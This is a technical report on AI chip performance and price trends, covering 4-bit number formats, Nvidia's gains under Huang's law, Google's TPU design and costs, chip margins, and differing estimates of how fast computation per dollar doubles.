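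FP4 can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. It becomes usable when a small block of numbers shares a scale. For example, a block might contain 0.012, −0.003 and 0.0008, with a shared scale of 0.002. Dividing by the scale gives 6, −1.5 and 0.4. FP4 stores the first two exactly and rounds 0.4 to 0.5, so multiplying back gives 0.012, −0.003 and 0.001, with the last number 25% too large. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, gives every 16 numbers an 8-bit scale, which brings storage to about 4.5 bits per number.

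In September 2025, Nvidia researchers reported training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, a 4-bit format. Its loss stayed within 1% of an FP8 run's for most of training, and the gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% at the end. Both models scored about 62.6% on a demanding test of general knowledge. The researchers kept about 15% of the large matrix layers in BF16. They also rounded gradients up or down at random, with odds chosen so that the errors average out.

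Closing even a 1.5% gap in loss can take much more training. In the same work, an 8-billion-parameter model trained in MXFP4, a rival 4-bit format with coarser scales, ended with a loss about one percentage point worse than in NVFP4 and needed 36% more tokens to catch up. FP4's speed advantage over FP8 is therefore probably smaller when training to the same loss, although the matching test scores suggest that the practical penalty is modest.

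In 2026, Nvidia used NVFP4 to pre-train a much larger model, Nemotron 3 Super, on 25 trillion tokens. The model has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token.

### Dally's breakdown and Huang's law

Dally also estimated how much each kind of improvement contributed to a thousandfold gain in inference speed on a single Nvidia chip. The comparison runs from the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion FP32 operations per second, to the H100, at 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended it to the B200, at 20,000 trillion FP4 operations per second with sparsity.

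| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions, including matrix units | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Larger chips | – | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

Dividing the gain between number formats and instructions is a matter of judgment. Going from 32 bits to 8 is two halvings, which would make a chip 4 times as fast by the usual rule that each halving doubles speed. Dally credits formats with a factor of 16, which is the square of the fourfold reduction in bits and matches the saving in multiplier area. The combined factor of 200 for formats and instructions is more reliable than either factor alone.

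Manufacturing, the source closest to Moore's law, accounts for only a factor of 2.5 in the thousandfold gain. Transistor counts grew faster, from 7.1 billion in the K20X to 80 billion in the H100, an 11-fold increase. A forecaster who assumed that transistor counts would double every two years, and that speed would rise in proportion, would have predicted a 32-fold gain over the decade, which is too low by a factor of about 31 on Dally's measure.

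For training, the forecaster's error shrinks to a factor of 8. Developers generally trained on the H100 in BF16, because FP8 training was still new, and at the dense rate, which is the same as for FP16, because training rarely uses sparsity. Throughput therefore rose from 3.94 trillion FLOP/s in FP32 to 990 trillion in BF16, a 250-fold gain and a quarter of the headline figure. These gains are also per chip, and prices rose. If an H100 cost eight times as much as a K20X had, the 32-fold prediction would have been about right for arithmetic per dollar.

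Peak rates leave out software improvements, so they may understate progress in that respect. Dally cites results from MLPerf, a benchmark that times companies' systems on standard training tasks. The H100 finished these tasks up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had in its first results two and a half years earlier, although the H100's FP16 peak was only 3.2 times as high. Better software alone made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast. These are the best cases among results that Nvidia selected, so a typical gain would be smaller.

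Nvidia's gains are known as Huang's law, after Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* traces the name to a 2018 keynote in which Huang said that GPUs had sped up some molecular simulations 25-fold in five years, compared with tenfold under Moore's law. Doubling every two years gives only a 5.7-fold gain in five years, so Huang was using a looser and faster version of Moore's law. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* credits the magazine IEEE Spectrum with the name and applies it to Dally's thousandfold gain.

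According to a later version of Huang's law, from 2024, performance rose a thousandfold in eight years. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this compares the P100 in FP16 with the B200 in FP4 using sparsity. The shorter format accounts for a factor of 4 and sparsity for a factor of 2. Without them, the gain is about 120- to 130-fold, still far above the 16-fold gain that Moore's law would give over the same period. But Del Sozzo and colleagues are right that the thousandfold figure is a poor basis for extrapolation, since nobody can keep halving the number of bits.

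Since the V100, growth in FP16 speed has been much closer to growth in transistor count. The V100 has 21.1 billion transistors, according to Nvidia, and Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* lists 336 billion for Rubin, a 16-fold increase in nine years. The FP16 rate rose 32-fold over the same period. Rubin has two large pieces of silicon instead of the V100's one, so perhaps half of the increase in transistors came from using more silicon rather than from higher density.

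The matrix unit thus seems to have given a one-time gain in performance, as the earlier switch from CPUs to GPUs did. FP16 arithmetic per transistor rose more than fourfold in the year from the P100 to the V100, then only doubled over the next nine years. Performance kept growing faster than transistor counts in large part because of shorter number formats. In the shortest format each chip supports, the arithmetic rate rose 280-fold from the V100 to Rubin, or about 18-fold per transistor.

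### The P100 and H100 compared per dollar

Epoch AI says the H100 provides 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100, at six times the price, but doesn't name the number formats behind that figure. The table compares different pairs of formats to narrow them down, using dense rates throughout. It uses the plug-in version of the P100, which reached about 9.5 trillion FLOP/s in FP32 and 19 trillion in FP16. With the slightly faster version that Larkin lists, the gains would be 5% to 10% smaller.

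| Format on the P100 | Format on the H100 | Gain per chip | Gain per dollar of purchase price | Doubling time over six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | FP32, ordinary units | 7 | 1.2 | 25 years |
| FP16 | FP16 | 52 | 8.7 | 1.9 years |
| FP32 | FP16 | 104 | 17 | 1.5 years |
| FP16 | FP8 | 104 | 17 | 1.5 years |
| FP32 | FP8 | 208 | 35 | 1.2 years |

The published figure fits a comparison of either the P100 in FP32 with the H100 in FP16, or the P100 in FP16 with the H100 in FP8. In both cases, the H100 uses half as many bits per number, which alone accounts for a factor of two.

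The figure of 17 is still reasonable for training. TOP500 describes FP32 as the P100's format for training and FP16 as its format for inference, while BF16 was standard on the H100. A developer who moved from FP32 on the P100 to BF16 on the H100 therefore got about 17 times as much peak arithmetic per dollar. Someone whose work needed ordinary FP32 gained almost nothing per dollar, because the price rose nearly as fast as the speed. A forecaster who measured hardware progress by FP32 ratings would have concluded that performance per dollar had stopped improving.

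Epoch AI has since compared chips by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving its number format scores no higher. On this measure the GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the P100 at 5.5 times its price after inflation, or 37 times the performance per dollar. Judging by these figures, Epoch AI rated the GB300 in FP4 and the P100 in FP16. A plain count of operations would then give 800 times the performance and about 145 times the performance per dollar. The adjusted figure is safer to extrapolate, but the plain count shows what a developer could gain by moving all the way to FP4.

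### How much further formats can shrink

Epoch AI judges that, by 2025, chip designers and developers had captured most of the easy gains from lower precision. Formats had shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, leaving little or no room to go further. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would reach a single bit. The shared scales also take up more of the storage as the numbers get shorter.

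Nvidia's recent designs fit this view, since the company has turned to other ways of raising its chips' ratings. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* notes that the chip is 1.5 times as fast as the B200 in FP4 and no faster in FP8 or BF16. Nvidia also cut back formats that matter less for current AI work, which it can do only once for each format. An eight-chip B300 system has a peak of 10 trillion FLOP/s in FP64, the 64-bit format that many scientific simulations need, compared with 296 trillion for the B200 system.

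With Rubin, Nvidia kept 4 bits as the shortest format and put more effort into sparsity. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the chip can skip near-zero values while running a model, and Nvidia says most models need no changes to benefit. Rubin's peak inference rate with sparsity is 50 quadrillion FLOP/s, only 1.4 times its dense rate of 35 quadrillion. Nvidia lists no sparse rate for training.

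Developers can still gain from shorter formats, however, because training practice lags behind what the chips can do. Rubin's dense FP4 rate is almost nine times its FP16 rate and twice its FP8 rate. A developer who still trains in BF16 could therefore gain the equivalent of several years of ordinary hardware progress by changing formats. Nvidia projects that Rubin can train a large model in a month with a quarter as many chips as the GB200 would need. Rubin's FP16 rate is less than twice the GB200's, so the projection probably assumes training in NVFP4. If 4-bit training works as well for the largest models as it has in Nvidia's runs, training computation per dollar could keep rising quickly for a few years after the formats stop getting shorter.

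## Google's TPU and other chips designed only for AI

In 2015, Google began using the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip it designed to do little except multiply matrices. Nvidia instead added matrix units to chips that still run many other kinds of program. Amazon later produced its own AI chips, including the Trainium series. In theory, recent versions offer two to three times as much arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's newest chips, but much of that advantage depends on who is buying them.

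### How the first TPU worked

Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, trace the TPU to a 2013 projection that Google would need to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day and the speech recognition ran on CPUs. Google aimed for ten times the price-performance of GPUs, and designed, built and deployed the chip in 15 months.

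The core of the chip is a grid of 65,536 cells, in 256 rows and 256 columns. Each cell can multiply two 8-bit integers and add the product to a running total. Engineers call this design a systolic array because data moves through it in regular pulses, like blood pumped by a heart. To multiply a list of 256 inputs by a block of weights, the array works as follows:

1. The chip loads one weight into each cell, where it stays while many lists of inputs pass through.
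2. Each input enters at the left edge of its own row and moves one cell to the right every clock cycle. Each row starts one cycle after the row above it.
3. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the product to the partial sum from the cell above, and passes the new sum to the cell below.
4. A finished sum leaves the bottom of each column.

The staggered start lines up each input with the right partial sum. The chip reads each input from memory once and uses it 256 times, and partial sums move down the column without going back to memory. Avoiding those memory reads saves a lot of energy.

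Once the array is full, it performs 65,536 multiply-adds per cycle. At 700 megahertz, its peak is 65,536 × 2 × 700 million, or about 92 trillion operations per second. These are integer operations, so they aren't strictly FLOP. Control circuits take up only 2% of the chip.

### The 2017 comparison with a CPU and a GPU

Jouppi and colleagues tested six neural networks that represented 95% of the TPU's work at Google. Two were plain layered networks, a type that made up 61% of the work. Two were LSTMs (29%), which process sequences such as speech or text, and two were convolutional networks (5%), which mostly process images. They compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and one of the two GPUs on an Nvidia K80 card, both of which Google had in its data centres in 2015.

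According to the paper's summary, the TPU is about 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPU and GPU it was compared with and has 30 to 80 times their performance per watt. The detailed results show a smaller advantage over the GPU than over the CPU.

| Measure | TPU's advantage over the Haswell CPU | TPU's advantage over the K80 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 14.5–29 times | 13–15 times |
| Performance per watt, including the host server | 17–34 times | 14–16 times |
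| Performance per watt, excluding the host server | 41–83 times | 25–29 times |

The lower figure in each range weights the six networks equally, while the higher one weights them by how much Google used them. Results for single networks ranged from no advantage over the K80 on one LSTM to 60 times its speed on a plain network.

The K80 and the TPU both use a 28-nanometre process, so a forecaster tracking transistor density would have expected no difference between them. The TPU's gain came from its design, including its use of 8-bit integers.

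Some of the TPU's lead over the K80 also came from response deadlines. For one network, Google's developers required 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds, which limited the K80 to 37% of its maximum throughput and the TPU to 80%. Training has no such deadline. Jouppi and colleagues also ran the K80 without its boost mode, which can raise its clock rate by up to 56%. If the K80's speed had risen by that much, the TPU's lead would still have been about 8 to 10 times.

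The TPU averaged only 23% of its peak speed, because on four of the six networks it spent much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that giving the TPU the K80's faster memory would have roughly tripled its speed.

Google's researchers could not publish what the company paid for the chips, so they used performance per watt as a proxy for performance per dollar of total cost. Power affects the cost of running a data centre, but the proxy leaves out the seller's profit. That omission would matter a great deal today, because a chip drawing one kilowatt for 3.9 years uses about $2,700 of electricity at an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, while Nvidia's B200 costs $30,000 to $40,000.

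### From running networks to training them

The first TPU could run trained networks but not train them. It handled only integers, treated the weights as fixed, and had slow memory. Google bought GPUs for training, so the TPU's large advantage in 2015 did not directly make training cheaper.

The second TPU, which Google announced in 2017, could train neural networks. It used floating-point numbers in the BF16 format and had much faster memory, and direct links between chips let many of them work on one neural network. By then Nvidia was adding matrix units to its own chips, and the technical gap between TPUs and Nvidia's chips has since largely closed. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the TPU v7 of 2025 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100. The FP8 peak of Nvidia's B200 is also about 2.3 times the H100's.

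Google now makes some TPUs mainly for inference and others mainly for training. The training chips have more memory and cost more. Epoch AI estimates that Google paid about $6,000 for a v5p, a training chip, and $2,700 for a v5e, an inference chip from the same generation.

### Epoch AI's price comparison

In 2026, Epoch AI compared 24 AI chips by performance per dollar of purchase price, as part of estimating that this measure grows 49% a year. It adjusted the scores for number format, as it did when comparing the GB300 with the P100. The table shows results for late 2025, with an H100 at its 2025 price set to 1.

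| Chip | Approximate price | Price basis | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $26,000 | Nvidia's sale price | 1.0 |
| GB200 | $37,000 | Nvidia's sale price | 1.8 |
| GB300 | $42,000 | Nvidia's sale price | 2.3 |
| Trainium2 | $4,000 | Amazon's procurement cost | 4.4 |
| TPU v6e | $4,100 | Google's procurement cost | 5.9 |

The GB300 and v6e scores are poor guides to training. The GB300's score depends on the chip's unusually high speed in FP4 and falls to about 1.6 in FP8, while the v6e is mainly an inference chip. The same method gives about 5.0 for the v7, which Google designed with training in mind and buys for about $12,000.

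More seriously, the table mixes two kinds of price. Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's full profit margin. Google designs its own chips and buys them from Broadcom, which handles the physical design and orders them from the manufacturer TSMC. Google therefore pays only the production cost plus Broadcom's margin. Amazon pays even less above production cost, because it owns the chip designer Annapurna Labs and its outside partners reportedly earn much less than Broadcom. Epoch AI acknowledges that this makes the price-performance of TPUs and Trainium look better than an outside buyer would probably get.

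### Removing the margins

Gross margin is the share of a product's sale price left after production costs. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce. At a price of $35,000, the middle of the range that Nvidia's chief executive gave, Nvidia's gross margin would be 82%. A v7 costs Broadcom about $5,050 to produce, so at a price of $12,000, Broadcom's gross margin is about 58%.

The B200 and v7 have almost the same 8-bit peak, so comparing them shows the effect of price clearly. The table uses the same scale as before, with an H100 at $26,000 set to 1.

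| Prices used | B200 | TPU v7 | TPU's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's sale price, Google's procurement cost | 1.7 | 5.0 | 3.0 times |
| Production cost for both | 9.2 | 11.8 | 1.3 times |
| Production cost for Nvidia, procurement cost for Google | 9.2 | 5.0 | 0.5 times |

Most of the threefold gap disappears when both chips are priced at production cost. Epoch AI's cost estimates are uncertain, so the remaining advantage could be from about 5% to 60%. The last row applies to Nvidia, which can use its own chips without paying its own margin. On these figures, Nvidia gets almost twice as much peak arithmetic per dollar as Google, and about twice as much as Amazon gets from Trainium2.

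Production cost also leaves out chip design and software development. Nvidia uses part of its margin to pay the engineers who do this work. Google pays for similar work through salaries that aren't included in the price of a TPU. The procurement figure therefore understates what TPUs cost Google, and the production figures understate the cost of both chips.

### What outside customers pay

Until recently, outsiders could only rent TPUs. Ghoshal (2026) reports in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* that Google has begun to sell them as hardware. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) write in *The Iron(wood) Throne* that the customers include Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Oracle.

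Google doesn't appear to have published a price per chip. IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* quotes a Morgan Stanley estimate that Google will sell 3.2 gigawatts of TPU systems for $84 billion in 2027, or about $26 billion per gigawatt. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports $35 billion of financing for a one-gigawatt deployment by Anthropic. If each chip and its share of the system drew 1 to 1.5 kilowatts, that would be $26,000 to $52,000 per chip. These amounts cover complete systems and probably newer chips, so they aren't comparable with the $12,000 for a v7.

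If Google sold the v7 at the 30% gross margin that Morgan Stanley assumes, the price would rise from Google's procurement cost of $12,000 to about $17,000, and the chip's advantage over the B200 would fall from 3 times to 2.1 times.

The rental market probably narrows the gap further. Liu (2026) reports in *Google TPU pays back investment in 1 year* that Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said Google recovers its spending on AI servers in less than two years overall, and in half that time on servers with its own chips. A server that pays for itself in one year must earn twice as much each year per dollar of cost as one that takes two. If those earnings came entirely from rent, and Nvidia servers took two years, customers would get only about 1.5 times as much peak arithmetic per dollar of rent from a v7 as from a B200. This estimate is rough because Kurian's two-year figure covers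 all of Google's AI servers and may include other revenue.

Measured performance points to a similar advantage. SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) found that the v7 delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than the B200 and B300 when running a large language model in FP8. The test covered inference, not training.

Buyers also differ in how they finance their chips. Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) adds that the interest compounds instead of being paid in cash. A dollar borrowed at 9% for 3.9 years grows to $1.40, so a company that borrowed the full cost on those terms would get 29% less computation for each dollar it eventually paid. A company with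 spare cash avoids the interest but gives up what the money could have earned elsewhere.

Outsiders also can't buy as many TPUs as they want, which limits how much they benefit from a low price. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, ranked cloud customers third in line for computing capacity, behind advanced AI research and Google's own products, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *Google 開始銷售 TPU 晶片，正式跨足半導體供應商行列* (2026).

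### What the price differences mean for forecasts

Two companies can pay very different prices for the same computation in the same year. The threefold gap between Google's cost for a v7 and an outside buyer's cost for a B200 equals about four years of hardware progress if price-performance doubles every 2.5 years. Forecasts based on Nvidia's prices would therefore underestimate how much training compute Google could afford, and forecasts based on Google's costs would overestimate how much most other developers could afford.

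The cheapest chip, Google's TPU v6e, is not representative of the industry. In the last quarter of 2025, it accounted for less than 3% of the spending that Epoch AI tracked and offered about 2.6 times the average performance per dollar of all the chips sold.

Changes in profit margins can also change the price-performance trend, even if the hardware stays the same. If competition from TPUs pushed Nvidia's gross margin on the B200 from 82% to 60%, the price would fall from $35,000 to $16,000 and performance per dollar would more than double. A forecaster who mistook this for faster technical progress would extrapolate a gain that Nvidia couldn't keep repeating, because it can't sell below cost for long. A shortage that let Nvidia raise its prices could hide technical progress.

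## How fast computation per dollar has grown, and why published estimates differ

Estimates of how long computation per dollar takes to double on AI hardware range from 1.5 to 5.1 years. Over a decade, the shorter doubling time gives about a hundredfold gain and the longer one about a fourfold gain. Both estimates come from a single study of graphics cards, and they differ mainly because they count different kinds of arithmetic.

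### The published series

In 2017 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimated the trend in GPU price-performance from launch prices and peak FP32 speeds. Its larger study, *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), treated each number format separately and used the prices shops charged. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 470 GPUs in 2022. In 2026 Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT studied Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, and Epoch AI averaged across the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025.

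All of these divide peak speed by purchase price. The last column gives the doubling time, with growth per year in brackets.

| Series | Period | Chips | Number format | Price | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | about 2007–2017 | Nvidia and AMD GPUs, Intel's Xeon Phi | FP32 | Launch | 3.0–4.8 years (15–26%) |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | 2011–2020 | Best-value GPUs | FP32 | Shop | 5.1 years (15%) |
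| AI Impacts, 2020 | 2015–2020 | Best-value GPUs | FP16, ordinary units | Shop | 3.0 years (26%) |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | 2015–2020 | Best-value GPUs | FP16, with matrix units | Shop | 1.5 years (58%) |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 2006–2021 | 470 GPUs | FP32 | One per model | 2.46 years (33%) |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 2006–2021 | 57 best-value GPUs | FP32 | One per model | 2.95 years (26%) |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 2006–2021 | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | FP32 | One per model | 2.07 years (40%) |
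| Epoch AI, 2022 | up to 2021 | 91 GPUs | FP16 | One per model | 2.30 years (35%) |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | mid-2000s–2025 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | FP32 | Launch | 2.5 years (32%) |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | up to 2025 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | FP16, with matrix units | Launch | 2.0 years (41%) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2023–2025 | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | Operations × bits | Paid by first owner | 1.7 years (49%) |

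Del Sozzo and colleagues found that peak speed doubled every 1.43 years in FP16 and every 1.67 years in FP32, while launch prices doubled every 5.03 years. The price-performance rates given for their study are the growth in speed divided by the growth in price.

Much of the older data was poor. AI Impacts described running calculations, getting unbelievable results and searching for the error, and warned that any remaining mistakes would probably be ones that made the results look believable. The Median Group estimated in 2018 that FP32 arithmetic per dollar was doubling every 1.5 years. Epoch AI found problems in the Median Group's figures, which the group then corrected.

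### Number formats and matrix units

The three results in AI Impacts' 2020 study differ because Nvidia was giving more of each chip's limited space to the formats that neural networks use, which left less room for the others. AI Impacts suggested that FP16 had improved quickly because it was "catching up" as designers gave it more space, and that this might not reflect more basic technical progress. In its 2017 data, by contrast, AI Impacts found no improvement in 64-bit (FP64) arithmetic per dollar over five years, and eventually a marked decline.

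A rough calculation supports the catching-up explanation. AI Impacts estimated that the first cards with matrix units brought a gain of about a factor of 3. The total gain over the five years, with matrix units included, was a factor of 10. Without the gain from those first cards, the increase would have been a factor of about 3 over five years, or tenfold per decade, which is the rate AI Impacts found for FP16 on the ordinary units. The difference between a three-year and a 1.5-year doubling time therefore seems to come from a single jump averaged over a short period.

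Epoch AI instead objected that the fast estimate rested on about nine data points. In its own larger dataset, FP16 and FP32 improved at almost the same rate. But the 95% interval for the FP16 estimate is wide, from 1.69 to 3.62 years, so there could still be a sizeable difference between the formats.

Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that a series should combine matrix units and ordinary units, since developers use whichever is faster. They say that some earlier analyses found FP16 growth rates 26 to 37 percentage points below theirs, partly because they kept the two separate. Del Sozzo and colleagues' FP32 series probably includes matrix units too, in the form of TF32, because it distinguishes speeds with and without sparsity, which Nvidia offers only on matrix units. Including matrix units would explain why their FP32 speeds double every 1.67 years, while Epoch AI's double every 2.31.

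Epoch AI's 2026 series avoids choosing a number format by counting bit-operations, which are operations multiplied by bits per number. The H100 can perform 990 trillion 16-bit (FP16) operations per second or 1,980 trillion 8-bit (FP8) operations per second, and both equal 15,840 trillion bit-operations per second.

A shorter number format still raises a chip's score if it increases speed by a larger factor than it reduces the number of bits. The B300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, so it scores 50% higher in FP4. Rating the closely related GB300 in FP8 instead of FP4 would lower the average performance per dollar of all chips sold at the end of 2025 by about 17%. The measure also counts matrix units in full, which raised the score from about 340 trillion on the P100 to 2,000 trillion on the V100.

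The 49% rate is too low for a developer who changes number formats. Moving from BF16 to FP8 training between early 2023 and late 2025 doubled the number of operations per bit-operation. That doubling equals about 29% growth a year over the period, which would compound with the 49% rate to give 92%.

### The argument over tensor operations

In about 2018, people interested in AI forecasting argued online over whether to count tensor operations, the arithmetic done by matrix units. One commenter held that slow growth in ordinary GPU speed was irrelevant because neural networks ran on newer, more specialised circuits. The commenter compared Nvidia's best card of 2008, at about 400 billion FLOP/s, with one from 2018 that performed 110,592 billion tensor operations per second, and called the gain roughly a thousandfold, though it is closer to 280-fold.

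An opponent replied that the comparison ignored price. The GTX 280 of 2008 cost $650 and had a peak of 620 billion FLOP/s (counting two operations per cycle), and the Titan V of 2017 cost $3,000 and reached about 110,000 billion. Performance per dollar therefore grew 38-fold in nine years, doubling every 1.7 years. This is faster than a Moore's law doubling every two years, which would give 23-fold growth, although the opponent called it slower. The opponent's conclusion holds only for ordinary FP32, where the Titan V reached about 15,000 billion FLOP/s. By that measure, performance per dollar grew about fivefold, doubling every 3.8 years, which is within the range AI Impacts found in 2017.

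The opponent had a stronger case in saying that nobody should extrapolate a sudden gain from matrix units. Measured in bit-operations, the GB300 of 2025 offers 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100 of 2016. Matrix units made the V100 about four times as fast in FP16 as it would have been with ordinary units alone. Excluding that factor leaves a ninefold gain over nine years, or a doubling every 2.8 years. So it was right to count tensor operations, but only as a one-time gain of about a factor of four.

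Readers of AI Impacts' 2017 page raised the same question about Google's TPU, and even those paying attention to number formats could easily confuse them. One reader asked why Google shouldn't quote the TPU's speed in whatever format worked for machine learning, then withdrew part of the comment after learning that the TPU available for rent was a newer model than the 8-bit chip they had in mind.

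### Which chips go into the average

In Epoch AI's 2022 data, the growth rate depends on which cards are included, even when the number format stays the same. Price-performance doubled every 2.95 years for the best-value card in each month and every 2.46 years for the average card, so the gap between good and bad value narrowed. Cards that appeared in well-known machine learning papers improved faster, doubling every 2.07 years.

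Part of the machine learning trend probably reflects changes in which cards researchers bought, which makes it less reliable for an AI forecast. The older cards in that group were average value for their time, while the newer ones were among the best value available. That source of improvement ends once researchers are buying the best-value cards. The group also has only 26 cards, and the overall trend is well within its 95% interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years. Epoch AI concluded that a doubling time of 2 years was too aggressive and settled on about 2.5.

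About half of the gap between AI Impacts' and Epoch AI's FP32 estimates arises because AI Impacts tracked only the cards with the lowest price per FLOP/s. Using launch prices, AI Impacts found that FP32 price-performance grew 20% a year, while Epoch AI found 33% for all cards and 26% for the best-value ones. Missing data could explain some of the rest. AI Impacts suspected that its list left out many cards, and it offered $20 to anyone in a popular Facebook group who could find one cheaper than its record of 3 cents per billion FLOP/s, but nobody claimed the money.

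A plain regression gives a card that hardly anyone bought as much weight as one that filled data centres. Del Sozzo and colleagues avoid this by keeping to Nvidia's data-centre line. Epoch AI's 2026 series deals with it directly by weighting each chip by its sales:

performance per dollar in a quarter = sum of (performance × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

If a dollar spent on an H100 at its 2025 price buys 1 unit of computation, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 0.9 units in early 2023, 1.0 in mid-2024 and 2.3 at the end of 2025. The average grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024 because most of the money was going to the H100. It then rose quickly as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, whose GB200 and GB300 accounted for 79% of spending by the last quarter of 2025.

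A steady rate of 49% a year doesn't summarize this history well. The fitted line is steeper than the actual rise from the first quarter to the last, which was about 40% a year (31% with the GB300 rated in FP8). The 90% interval of 36% to 66% reflects the scatter of the twelve quarters around the line, but not the larger problem that those quarters contain only one change of chip generation. A fit to the same series in mid-2024 would have suggested that progress had nearly stopped.

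Sales weighting also makes the average change for reasons that have nothing to do with technology. Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, scored only 0.3 and accounted for about a tenth of spending in late 2024 and early 2025. Its sales had almost ended by the last quarter of 2025. Without the H20, the average for the first quarter of 2025 would have been 9% higher.

### Launch prices, shop prices and inflation

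For its 2020 study, AI Impacts gathered 38,138 shop prices for 352 GPUs from Passmark, a benchmarking site that appears to take them from Amazon, Newegg and eBay. AI Impacts dropped the cheapest 5% of prices in each short period, since the price of a single card on clearance isn't representative of the market. The table shows how many years computation per dollar took to grow tenfold.

| Arithmetic counted | Launch prices | Shop prices |
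|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 12.5 | 17 |
| FP16, ordinary units | 8 | 10 |
| FP16, with matrix units | 4 | 4.5 |

Shop prices give slower growth in every row, partly because shops often cut the price of older cards. Buyers in 2011 could therefore already get more computation per dollar than they would have at launch prices, so later progress started from a higher level. The launch-price series for FP32 also begins earlier, in 2007, and starting it in 2011 lengthens the time to 13.5 years. Cryptocurrency miners drove prices up in 2017, but this explains little of the gap, because ending the shop-price series in 2016 only shortens the time from 17 years to 16.

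AI Impacts preferred shop prices, which suit a researcher buying a few cards but are less useful for a company ordering tens of thousands of data-centre chips, because they omit quantities and bulk discounts. Epoch AI's 2026 series is closer to what such a company pays. In it, the H100's price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, which gives buyers 15% more computation per dollar from the same chip. The series uses a single price for each of the other chips, so it misses any later discounts on them. For Google's and Amazon's chips, it uses procurement cost instead of a sale price, which raises the average a little.

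Adjusting for inflation makes a smaller difference. Epoch AI's 49% is in constant 2025 dollars and falls to 45% without the adjustment. AI Impacts' 2020 study also adjusts for inflation, while Epoch AI's 2022 study reports no adjustment. If its prices are unadjusted, correcting for inflation of 2% a year would shorten its 2.46-year doubling time to about 2.3 years. A forecaster can use either kind of figure, as long as the spending forecast uses the same kind of dollars.

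### GPUs against the CPU trend

Long-run price-performance series for computers mostly describe CPUs and the machines that preceded them. One series, which Epoch AI takes from AI Impacts, shows that computation per dollar has grown tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940, or doubled every 2.3 years. Epoch AI's review lists the same rate for FLOP/s per dollar in a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Studies that measured instructions per second found shorter doubling times of 1.6 or 1.7 years. In 2017, AI Impacts also reported much faster growth over the previous 25 years, at tenfold every four years.

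The table extends each trend from 2006 to 2021, the 15 years that Epoch AI's 2022 dataset covers. The CPU row compounds the growth rates for the fastest microprocessors on SPEC integer and assumes that CPU prices rose at the rate of inflation.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every four years | 1.2 years | 5,600 times |
| Long-run trend since 1940 | 2.3 years | 88 times |
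| 470 GPUs, FP32 | 2.46 years | 68 times |
| Best-value GPUs, FP32, shop prices | 5.1 years | 8 times |
| CPUs, ordinary programs | 5.2 years | 7 times |

By Epoch AI's estimates, computation per dollar grew about nine times as much for GPUs as for CPUs between 2006 and 2021, but GPUs still fell slightly short of the trend since 1940. GPU progress looks unusually fast mostly because CPUs fell behind the long-run rate while GPUs stayed close to it. A 2006 forecast that extended the long-run trend would have been about 30% too high for GPUs by 2021, while one that assumed tenfold growth every four years would have been too high by a factor of about 80.

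In AI Impacts' slowest series, which tracks the best-value card at shop prices using only ordinary FP32, GPUs improved hardly faster than CPUs, so buyers benefited almost entirely from the initial switch to GPUs. In 2017 the cheapest CPU that AI Impacts found cost 71 cents per billion FLOP/s, about 24 times the record low for GPUs. That ratio is rough, because it compares measured CPU speed with theoretical peak GPU speed, and different versions of the CPU test, Geekbench, disagreed by a factor of five. The CPU row in the table has a similar weakness, because peak FP32 speeds rose faster than the speed of ordinary programs as Intel widened its vector instructions.

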